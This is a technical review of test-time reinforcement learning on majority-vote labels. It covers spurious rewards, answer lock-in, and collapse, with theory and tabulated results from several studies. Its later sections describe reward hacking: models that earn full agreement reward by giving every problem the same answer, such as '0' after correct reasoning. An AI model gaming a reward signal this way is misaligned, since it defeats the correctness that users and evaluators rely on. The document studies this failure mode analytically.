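It is less clear what the model learned from the majority votes. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 18.5% to 37.4% for single solutions, but only from 50.3% to 58.5% for the 64-sample vote. In the run with gold answers, the share of solutions with an extractable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Solutions without an extractable answer score 0 whether they are labeled by votes or by gold answers. The two kinds of update may therefore point in a similar direction partly because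 both train the model to finish its solutions and put the answer in the right place, which can happen even when the majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues do not separate this effect from better reasoning.

They also relabeled solutions from step 20 with the votes of the untrained model. These old labels were nearly as accurate as the new ones (33% against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for the new labels. Most of the loss was shrinkage, which slows training more than it misdirects it, so this result need not contradict the finding by Shafayat and colleagues that fixed labels worked about as well as renewed ones.

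### Training almost entirely on false majorities

He et al. trained a model with nearly no correct labels. They sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and selected 32 DAPO problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems, taking a new vote over eight solutions each time. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 majority answers were correct, and after step 100 none were. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems still improved.

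Cancellation does not easily explain this result, because the set was small, the model saw the same problems repeatedly, and hardly any correct majorities remained to provide a signal. He et al. suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. In a similar run on 32 randomly chosen problems, the model's output distribution moved about half as far from its starting point as it did with 512 problems. That could explain why the false labels did little harm elsewhere, but not why accuracy rose. Learning to finish solutions in the expected format would explain the rise.

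In an even smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on six MATH problems, one at a time, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, not a vote, and it mostly favored wrong solutions. The two test problems were also easy cases for this kind of training, since the model had already learned to solve both when trained on them directly.

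### Gains from random and deliberately wrong rewards

If format accounts for much of the gain, rewards with no information about correctness should work too. The large gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from random rewards on MATH-500 fit this. Shao and colleagues also tried two other spurious rewards, one for matching a deliberately wrong answer and one for answer format alone. (The figures differ slightly between versions of the paper.)

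| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct answer format only | 13.8 |

Majority answers gained only three points more than labels chosen to be wrong.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* trained models by rewarding only solutions that matched a wrong majority answer. This noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but it did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. The paper attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems had been in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model's rate was 20% on AIME 2024 and zero on AIME 2025 and on a version of LiveMathBench released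 after the model.

According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the model was already likely to produce memorized solutions but not the required answer format, so even a random reward could bring out those solutions once the model had learned the format. This responds to the objection, raised in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), that a model that had memorized the answers should have scored well from the start. Changing the prompt can have an effect similar to that of training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

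*Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards can have a systematic effect because of GRPO's clipping rule. The rule compares each token's probability with its value before the update and typically allows the ratio to vary between 0.8 and 1.2. Within that range, random upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above it, the rule blocks further upward pushes, so only downward ones remain, and below it the reverse happens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with probability 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can be that high, so clipping can only push this token up. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping can push either way. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already assigns a high probability, whether that is a memorized solution or a useful habit.

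To rule out memorization, *Reasoning or Memorization?* generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random rewards or false majority labels it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. The correct reward had an extra advantage because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number. The experiment did not include ordinary majority votes, which are sometimes right, so it does not show that training on majority votes fails on new problems.

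Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone does not improve accuracy. The paper also offers a model of how spurious rewards could help without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two, although neither prompt contained a real problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that random-reward training can make a skill more usable if the prompt can already elicit it from the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations and concludes that the question is still open, partly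 because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

None of this explains the gradient measurements, because random rewards gave updates with almost no alignment to the gold update at any batch size. Wilson and colleagues also measured the gradients at a point where clipping has no effect. So votes can carry real information while clipping, format and memorized answers also add gains. Wilson and colleagues ran their full training comparison only on a Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much votes contribute without those other effects.

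### Would errors also cancel in a process reward model?

A process reward model also learns from gradients summed over many problems, so wrong majority answers might harm it less than the inverted labels on a single problem suggest. What follows is inferred from the results above, not from an experiment on step labels.

Suppose a common mistake, such as counting an overlap twice, occurs in solutions to 100 problems. Where the majority answer is correct, the mistaken step gets a label of 0.1 and the sound alternative gets 0.8. Where the mistake wins the vote, the mistaken step gets 0.9 and the sound one 0.1. A model that cannot tell the two groups of problems apart learns the average labels. If the mistake wins on 30 of the problems, the mistaken step averages 0.34 and the sound one 0.59, so the model still ranks them correctly. If it wins on 60, the mistaken step averages 0.58 and the sound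 one 0.38, so the model learns to prefer the mistake. The errors cancel only if each kind of mistake loses the vote often enough on the problems where it occurs.

Errors may cancel out less here than in GRPO. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so anything that shifts all their rewards equally drops out, but process reward models usually learn absolute scores. False majorities are more common on hard problems, where they give sound steps low labels, so the model might learn to give low scores to any step that looks like part of a hard problem. Developers also often train a process reward model for several passes over one fixed set of labels, so it may memorize individual errors.

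Any mistaken preference that survives this training affects the model's rewards on every new problem. These reward errors would be biased in the same direction even if the original wrong majority answers had nothing in common.

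## How does a confident error become permanent on a problem?

When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, every update on that problem rewards the wrong answer and makes it more likely to win the next vote, though the rest of the batch may suffer little harm. He et al. worked out how fast this feedback runs and under what conditions the model ends up giving the same answer every time.

### How a vote multiplies the odds of its winner

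Suppose each update looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the current model $\pi_k$. The penalty has strength $\beta$ and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The update then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

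To find the best $\pi$, multiply the current probability of every solution $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to 1. Call this new distribution $\pi^*$. The expression above equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. With a majority vote, $r$ is 1 for solutions that match the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, then

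$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor whether it is right or wrong.

If a false majority answer has probability 0.40, the correct answer has probability 0.30, and $\beta = 1$, the odds of the false answer are 0.67. The update multiplies these odds by 2.72, which gives 1.81, or a probability of 0.64. Two more updates raise the probability to 0.83 and then 0.93. Over the same three updates, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03, and a vote over 64 samples then has practically no chance of picking it.

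This calculation penalizes distance from the current model, which changes with each update. If training instead penalized distance from the original model, repeated updates could not go beyond the first multiplication, and the false majority would stop at 0.64. GRPO normally has a penalty of this kind, but it helps only if it is strong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is already above 0.999. Lin and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

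### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

A real update does not reach $\pi^*$. He and colleagues assume that it covers a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the first update in the example takes the false majority from 0.40 to 0.42 instead of 0.64. They prove that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1 under two assumptions: the majority answer is the same at every update, and $\gamma$ never falls below some fixed minimum $\gamma_{\min}$. Near the end, each update multiplies the probability of all other answers by at most about

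$$1 - \gamma_{\min}\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.1$, that probability halves roughly every eleven updates. The solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, so in theory a model can keep producing many different solutions that reach the same wrong answer.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a large enough vote picks the model's most probable answer, which the reward then makes even more probable. But this treats each problem in isolation, when training on one problem can also shift the model's answers to another. A small vote also sometimes picks a less probable answer by chance.

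They checked the theorem on four MATH-500 problems, training on one problem at a time. Each vote used 1,024 solutions, so chance had almost no effect on the outcome. The table gives the majority answer's vote share in percent.

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, no. 187 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 79.9 | 99.0 |
| Level 1, no. 262 | 15.1 | 39.8 | 90.1 | 99.4 |
| Level 3, no. 122 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 84.3 | 98.5 |
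| Level 3, no. 146 | 12.7 | 39.4 | 91.1 | 99.8 |

The majority answer never changed. On problem 187, only one solution in fifteen gave that answer at the start, and by the end almost all of them did. This confirms the theorem where its assumptions hold, but ordinary training uses far fewer solutions per vote and many problems at once.

In a larger set of single-problem runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight solutions per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, not a vote. They tracked the model's preferred solution, which is the one it writes when it always chooses the most likely token. This solution went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of what it already preferred.

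Whether a problem changed seemed to depend on which of the eight solutions earned the highest reward. On the two problems that improved, that solution was usually correct even while the model's most likely solution was wrong. These runs support the idea that training strengthens existing preferences, but they can't show how often training on majority votes would do the same. The majority answer can be correct when the most likely single solution is wrong. In that case, training on votes could correct that solution without changing the majority answer.

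### The early period in which the majority still changes

Under ordinary TTRL conditions, the majority answer to a problem can change early in training. Lin and colleagues took votes over 64 solutions and measured the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer differs from the one at the previous step. The rate typically rose early in training, then fell sharply as the model settled on its answers.

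Correct answers nearly disappeared over the same period. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes near the start of training and almost none by the final third. The share of correct samples, apparently on these same problems, fell from 41.1% while the flip rate was high to 3.3% after the collapse. Problems that lost their correct majority rarely recovered it.

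The GRPO advantages help explain why recovery is so rare. Suppose 31 of 32 solutions give the wrong majority answer and one gives the correct answer. Each of the 31 gets an advantage of +0.18, while the correct solution gets −5.57, so the update strongly discourages the correct answer. If all 32 agree on the wrong answer, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Once a false majority is this large, training on the problem itself cannot correct it, and any correction has to come from training on other problems.

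Lin and colleagues call the early period the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. Lin and colleagues based interventions on the flip rate because it fell before test accuracy did and a developer can compute it without gold answers. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so a low rate shows only that the votes have become stable.

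### How many problems does training damage?

Lin and colleagues also sorted the problems by what happened to them during training. The table gives percentages of each benchmark's problems and omits the intermediate categories.

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Right throughout | Wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 24.1 | 55.4 |
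| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 63.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 74.4 | – |

Across all three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 21.6% of the problems fell into the degraded category and 0.7% into the learned one, a ratio of 31 to 1. Llama accounts for nearly four fifths of the degraded MATH-500 cases, so the ratio is weak evidence about the other two models. Lin's team suggests that the damage is worst when problems are moderately hard for the model. A model that can solve hardly any of the problems has few correct majorities to lose, and a strong model rarely gives a wrong answer nearly as many votes as the correct one.

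The ratio also depends on the thresholds used to classify problems. The classification compares the share of correct samples at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five. A problem counts as degraded if the share starts at 0.5 or more and falls by more than 0.2. A fall from 0.75 to 0.50 qualifies, although the correct answer might still win every vote. A problem counts as learned only if the share starts below 0.15 and reaches at least 0.5, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.90 is classed as "marginal stable" instead. These uneven thresholds probably had little effect on Llama's MATH-500 result, since only 0.4% of its problems fall in the marginal stable category and the share fell by an average of 0.63 on its degraded problems.

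Those large losses are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. If 53.8% of the problems lose 0.63 each, and the other categories change as reported, Llama's average share of correct samples should fall by about 36 percentage points. But its reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a fall of about nine points, but reported accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

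Lin and colleagues argue that gains on problems the model could already solve hide the damage. This is inconsistent with their own figures for Llama, because the problems it got right throughout were only 2.8% of the set, and its accuracy on them fell slightly. The reported accuracy may come from the best checkpoint and the categories from the last ones, but they do not say so. There is therefore stronger evidence that the votes first change and then settle while correct minority answers disappear than that Llama got worse on more than half of the problems.

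### A race between two close answers

The convergence theorem takes the majority answer as given. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the probability that each answer becomes permanent. They trained models to answer ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro with a single letter and no reasoning, so ten scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of all the answers to a question.

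Suppose the two leading answer letters have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. In a vote over eight samples, the runner-up wins 39% of the time. Each win makes the winning answer a little more probable, and so more likely to win again. The leader gains on average, but near a tie that gain is small and the luck of single votes matters more. Once one answer is clearly ahead, luck is very unlikely to reverse the lead. This happens long before the answer reaches 95% probability, the threshold at which Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in. Among 1,792 locked-in questions that they kept in training, no leading answer was overtaken.

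How much luck matters depends on the step size $\eta$, which measures how far one update moves the gap between the two scores. Each vote adds a random change of about the size of $\eta$, and the race lasts for about $1/\eta$ votes. Random changes add up with the square root of their number, so the total is about $\eta \times \sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta}$. If the gap at the start is $\zeta_0$, and every answer has its own independent score, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

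$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where the constant $\bar\sigma$ reflects the noise of the votes. The runner-up's chance is 31% if the gap is half as large as the noise $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, 16% if they are equal, and 2% if the gap is twice as large. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the noise and would reduce a 31% chance to 16%.

Luck can also favor the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. If the runner-up won the vote on any of these, it would correct the model.

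### What the kernel measures

In a real network, all ten answer scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises one letter's score also moves the others. The kernel $K = JJ^\top$ measures this coupling, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of each score with respect to each trained parameter. Its entry for two letters is large when the same parameter changes affect both. An update that would change independent scores by $\eta\,\xi$ changes the actual scores in proportion to $K\xi$.

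This gives the trailing answers an influence on the race. They mostly lose votes, so training pushes their scores down, and the kernel passes part of each push on to the two leaders. As an invented example, suppose that lowering C's score by 1 lowers A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. Each time training pushes C down by that much, A loses 0.2 relative to B. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover, and they include it as a shift $B_K$:

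$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B_K}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

If $B_K$ is negative and larger in magnitude than $\zeta_0$, the leading answer will probably lose. A smaller learning rate makes this outcome more certain because it reduces the luck but not the spillover.

To test the law, they measured the kernel for every question before training and simulated the training 2,000 times with the kernel held fixed. They compared the simulation's forecasts with those of a logistic regression on the starting probabilities, fitted to the actual outcomes. They scored both on questions whose outcome was still open, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The simulation's score was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the regression's, although they had fitted nothing in the simulation to the outcomes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,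 the simulation scored 0.117 and the regression about 0.183. The formula did almost as well as the simulation, but much worse without the spillover term.

The exact percentages are less reliable. They were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the 7-billion-parameter one. The formula also covers only cases where two answers compete. When a check before training showed that the formula might not apply and three or more letters were close, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time.

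The experiments with shared training are closer to TTRL. When 64 questions trained the same parameters together, the initial leader won on 68%, close to the predicted 67%. When each question trained alone, it won on 83%. Training on other questions therefore overturned many leads that would otherwise have lasted, which weakens the assumption that the majority never changes. Hwang and colleagues did not test long reasoning, where many different solutions lead to the same answer, so their probabilities may not carry over to mathematics. The early race between answers probably does carry over, since it fits the rise and collapse of the flip rate on MATH-500.

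### Step labels that change with the model

A developer can compute step labels once, from the untrained model, or renew them as the model trains. No published experiment seems to have compared the two, but the odds update shows what to expect after lock-in. It multiplies the probability of every complete solution that ends at the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. This also holds among the solutions that share the same opening steps. So if $q(s)$ is the share of continuations from step $s$ that reach the majority answer, its odds grow by the same factor:

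$$\frac{q'(s)}{1-q'(s)} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q(s)}{1-q(s)}.$$

The table uses the earlier problem, whose correct answer is 18 and whose majority answer is 12, with 7 of 16 votes. Its values are calculated using the original shares as exact probabilities and full updates with $\beta = 1$. The last column shows how often the model writes each step after three updates, relative to how often it did before them.

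| Step | Fixed label | Renewed, one update | Renewed, three updates | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.375 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Sound step | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Sound step that settles the solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Faulty step leading to 12 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Faulty step leading elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The renewed label of the sound step rises to 0.74, but only because the model now tends to abandon the correct reasoning after it. The gap between this label and the faulty step's label shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25. With more updates, almost every step that the model still writes gets a label near 1, so the labels hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones. The sound step that settles the solution keeps its label of zero and becomes nine times rarer, so a developer who collects new solutions will find few examples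 of it. Fixed labels preserve the full inversion, but they at least come from a model that still writes correct solutions.

Before lock-in, however, renewed labels can change from a false majority to a correct one, or the reverse, and chance in a few early votes may decide which. Labels fixed before training preserve both narrow correct majorities and false ones. A developer can also use a larger vote if it happens only once, which reduces the role of chance but can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

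Keeping the labels fixed does not stop the model from locking into an answer, because the rewards still push it toward that answer. In an extreme test, He and colleagues took one vote over eight solutions for each of 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates from those old solutions. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues, who also kept the labels fixed but continued to sample new solutions, saw no such failure. Reusing old solutions may therefore have contributed more to the failure than keeping the old labels.

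## Why does long training on agreement make a whole model collapse?

Lock-in happens separately on each problem, and the model can lock into different answers on different problems. If training on majority votes continues for long enough, the model may instead give the same answer to every problem, which makes agreement nearly perfect but leaves accuracy close to zero.

A model can collapse because the reward compares a solution only with other solutions to the same problem. The average reward on a problem is the vote share, which cannot exceed 1. A model can reach that maximum by solving every problem every time or by answering "1" to everything. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a constant answer is therefore an optimal solution to the training objective. They expect training to produce a model that gives a constant answer if that is easier to learn than the mathematics.

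Gold answers prevent a model from earning high reward by giving every problem the same answer, because that answer would match on only a few problems. Majority votes taken once from the model before training prevent this almost as well, since they differ from problem to problem and stay fixed as the model changes. This probably explains why training stayed stable when Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels in advance. Their runs also penalized moving away from the original model, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001.

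### The decline on DAPO

When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, its test accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 updates. As accuracy then fell, the model's agreement with the majority vote suddenly jumped, and so did its divergence from the base model. After 1,200 updates, it answered every prompt with 1 and a string of incoherent tokens.

Each update used 16 problems, so one pass through the 17,398 problems took nearly 1,100 updates. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems, presumably before any problem had come up twice. Lock-in on single problems can't explain a decline this early, because it takes repeated updates on the same problem. Learning from some problems must have changed the model's answers to others. On the easier MATH set of 12,000 problems, the decline came only after more than two passes.

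When the model was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy stayed high. It again settled on a single response to nearly every problem, but since accuracy stayed high, the response apparently differed between problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the votes on such a small set soon become unanimous, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. In a large set, the samples still disagree on some problems, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

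### Correct reasoning followed by the answer 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse outside mathematics. They trained several small models on 1,024 problems each. For each problem, they took a vote over 16 solutions and used eight of them for the update. They had used known answers to select problems that the untrained model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. The collapse can therefore happen even when no problem is beyond the model's ability.

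| Model | Training problems | Result of training on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Improved and remained stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | Improved |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Agreement jumped, then accuracy fell |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |

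The two general-purpose Qwen rows may describe the same run, because the paper's main text names the 3-billion-parameter model and its appendix names the smaller one.

In two solutions from update 846, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly but gave 0 as its final answer. The first problem was to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams. The second was to find the maximum speed of a wheel that a torque $\tau_0$ drives against friction proportional to its speed, and the model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$, where $k$ is the friction constant. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples also answered 0.

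False labels alone don't seem to cause the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the gold answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept the labels fixed. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were false. For the Qwen models, mostly false labels that stayed fixed did less harm than votes that changed with the model. But the standard runs lasted only 496 updates, and the collapse on science came after 500, so a longer test might have gone worse.

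### What a constant answer does to step labels

Suppose a developer uses the collapsed model to label the steps in a worked solution to the sucrose problem. Every continuation ends at 0, so 0 is the majority answer and every step gets the label 1, whether or not it calculates the moles correctly. If the developer used the gold answer, 68.4 grams, every step would get the label 0. Neither set of labels distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Copying the voted outcome to every step would also mark them all as right, and a filter that keeps only problems with high agreement would keep every problem.

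Yet the model still calculated the correct values in both examples. The final answer can't be used to judge the steps because the model no longer derives it from them. A process reward model could in principle still learn from such reasoning, but not from labels based on the final answer.

Sometimes the collapse also ruins the reasoning. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote incoherent text before its answer, so its solutions contained little worth labeling. Whether the reasoning stays coherent may depend on the model, the problems or the length of training. Either way, a developer can avoid constant-answer labels by collecting step labels before the collapse, though some of those labels may still come from ordinary false majorities.

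### Changing the settings and the number of problems

To test whether better settings would prevent collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and with four rewards based on token probabilities. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of samples per problem and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Early in training, majority votes worked as well as gold answers and sometimes better. But the paper reports that performance eventually declined under every setting, or in another passage, "nearly all" of them. Even when they combined the most stabilizing settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

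Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to fail. Rewarding a solution's total probability made answers shorter and shorter, because each added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

The number of problems mattered more than the settings. He and colleagues trained the same model on subsets of DAPO, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. The middle column below is calculated from those figures. Reward hacking here means the reward rises while its agreement with correctness falls.

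| Training problems | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

Training on 32 problems caused no collapse in any of three random seeds, while training on 512 caused collapse in all three. A small set may change the model only locally, as He and colleagues suggest, but how often each problem is repeated may also help explain the difference. The model's answer to a problem that comes up 600 times can lock in early, after which the problem stops contributing to the updates. Lock-in may make a false majority permanent on that problem, but it also limits how much the problem can affect the model's other answers.

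The boundary between 128 and 512 problems applies to one model and one source of problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten passes over 919 old AIME problems and it did not collapse, and Rahman and colleagues' mathematics model stayed stable on 1,024 problems.

### Using the time of collapse to compare models

Some models lasted much longer than others before collapsing, so He and colleagues proposed using the "Model Collapse Step" to estimate how well a model would respond to ordinary training with gold answers. They define it as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. In a collapsed model, almost every sample gives the same wrong answer and earns a reward of 1, so almost every reward is wrong.

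Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with gold answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy on a single attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up the test, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Testing all seven took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with gold answers.

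Seven models is a small sample, though, and their collapse steps fall into two groups, from 14 to 22 and from 112 to 195. The measure may separate the two groups well without reliably ranking the models within each. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no gold answers, but reward accuracy can't be calculated without them. A developer without gold answers would have to watch for another sign, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

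A model's earlier training affects how long it lasts before collapsing. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by update 200, while a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama-3.2-3B base model improved under majority votes after they had fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and improved more if they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help it learn from votes.

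### How problems push each other toward one answer

The theory of lock-in treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why adding problems makes training less stable. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that affect the answers to all problems at once. His model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, $+$ and $-$. The preference for $+$ on problem $i$ is

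$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly. In a language model, this shared direction might be a tendency toward short answers or toward a particular number. The probability of answering $+$ is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. If the vote is over three samples, the average push that a problem's reward gives to its own preference is

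$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is always toward the leading answer. It is weak when that answer's probability $p$ is near 0.5, because either answer can easily win the vote, and when $p$ is near 1, because little is left to change. It is strongest at about $p = 0.79$.

Suppose the model favors $+$ with probability 0.6 on half the problems and $-$ with the same probability on the other half. The two halves push the shared parameter in opposite directions by 0.048 each, so the pushes cancel. Now suppose chance shifts every preference toward $+$ by 0.1. The model becomes more confident on the problems where it favors $+$, so their push grows to 0.058, while the opposing push shrinks to 0.037. The difference shifts every preference further toward $+$.

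If both halves start at 0.9 instead, the same shift shrinks, because the push toward $+$ falls from 0.072 to 0.068 while the opposing push rises to 0.076. Ding's general condition is that a shared shift grows while the slope of $F$, averaged over the problems, is positive. If the model is equally confident on all problems, the condition holds when the leading answers have probabilities below 0.79.

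For a collapse, the shift must become large enough to reverse the problems that favor $-$ before they settle on that answer. Each problem's own parameter $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared parameter gets a signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the individual preferences without slowing the shared shift. The critical number of problems is approximately

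$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $a$ is the initial strength of each preference, and $F^*$ is the maximum push, about 0.096.

Ding's simulations of this model largely confirmed the formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers that started at a probability of 0.62, the transition came at about 540 problems. In runs that collapsed, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number of problems from 60 to 5,750. When every leading answer started above 0.79, no problem changed its answer, even with much longer training. The 540 problems are close to He and colleagues' boundary, but this doesn't confirm the result, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

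Other results are consistent with a role for confidence. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the one-third of DAPO problems with the highest initial agreement, and it did not collapse in three passes. In comparisons by He and colleagues, the base models started with more varied output than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. It received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. It first trained briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes over three samples.

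Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second score from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that raises every score equally. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. He then restored the shared direction by adding one adjustable number to all the scores. When this coupling was weak, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, compared with 335 of 336 when it was at least as strong as an update's effect on a problem's own score.

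The design guarantees part of this contrast. Swapping the halves of an input reverses the sign of the subtracted score, so the network has to give opposite answers to an input and its mirror image. It therefore cannot answer $+$ to every possible input, however it is trained. The experiment shows convincingly that a constant answer needs some shared parameter, but it is weaker evidence that the shared push grows as the theory describes.

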